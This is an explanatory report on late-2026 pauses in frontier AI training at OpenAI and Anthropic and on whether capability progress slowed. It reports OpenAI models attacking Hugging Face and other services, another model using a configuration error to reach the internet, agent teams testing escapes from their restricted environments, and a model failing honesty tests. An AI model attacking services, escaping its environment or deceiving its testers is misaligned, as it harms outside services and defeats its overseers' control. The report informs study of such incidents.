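| OpenAI: training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, ending on 1 October |
| OpenAI: October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | cancelled; GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | at least six weeks, from November to January |

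The August pause followed an attack by OpenAI's models on the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), smaller training runs continued, but the largest planned reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, stayed on hold. OpenAI's largest run restarted on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

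In September another OpenAI model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to escape from their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws the agents found before training resumed. The Tribune reports that, according to OpenAI, the work took 11 days.

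OpenAI cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed tests of safety and alignment, including honesty (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). It still released a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, between two and seven weeks after the cancelled model was due.

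Anthropic's delay affects pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes chief executive Dario Amodei as saying that the company wanted better alignment and stronger protection against theft of the model. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that smaller research projects continue and that Amodei has said he will extend the delay if security isn't good enough by January.

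### Did progress slow?

No public measure clearly shows a slowdown. On 23 October, GPT-6 Astra still shared first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, seven weeks after its release (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). At the index's recent pace of 14 points a year, we would expect a gain of only about two points in seven weeks, so a plateau that short is only weak evidence of a slowdown.

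The top score on another index, from the company Artificial Analysis, rose quickly soon afterwards. PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices* puts it at 59 in late October, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* puts it at 65 after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November. Neither article gives the version of the index, so a change in the tests could account for some of the rise.

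*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concluded from METR's tests of public models that the abilities most useful for AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure. METR also found that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, based on a visit that ended on 29 October (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). Anthropic's pretraining delay had not yet begun, so the finding can't show the delay's effect.

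The pauses were too short to show up reliably in any of these measures. Eleven days of progress adds less than half a point to Epoch's index. A delay in pretraining would also not show up until months later, when the postponed model would otherwise have been ready. Even if Anthropic stopped all progress for six weeks every year, a pace of 1.9 times the old one would fall only to about 1.7 times.

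A pause at one company may delay the whole field even less, because its rivals can carry on. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company with a three-month lead stopped for six months, the best model in the world would be at most about three months late.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders can't check Anthropic's delay, because nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one. The essay accepts that Anthropic moved something, because the company's share prospectus mentioned a delay of more than a month and a false statement there would carry legal risk. But Anthropic kept releasing new products in the meantime.

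AI companies don't intend to stop. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and argues for slowing down enough to make it safe. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) replies that making the risk very small would take many years. The United States doesn't have that long a lead over China, so Lifland thinks a slowdown on this scale would probably need an international agreement.

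Amodei's proposed limits on self-improvement could matter more than a single pause. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to make future models more capable, and he wants a law requiring every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days. If each generation of models improves on the last by no more than a fixed factor, and there is a minimum wait between generations, then there is no singularity date, because infinitely many generations can't fit into a finite time unless the gaps between them shrink towards zero. A 90-day wait would allow at most about four generations a year. However, Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic's rule exempts safety research and lets the company decide which research counts as safety.
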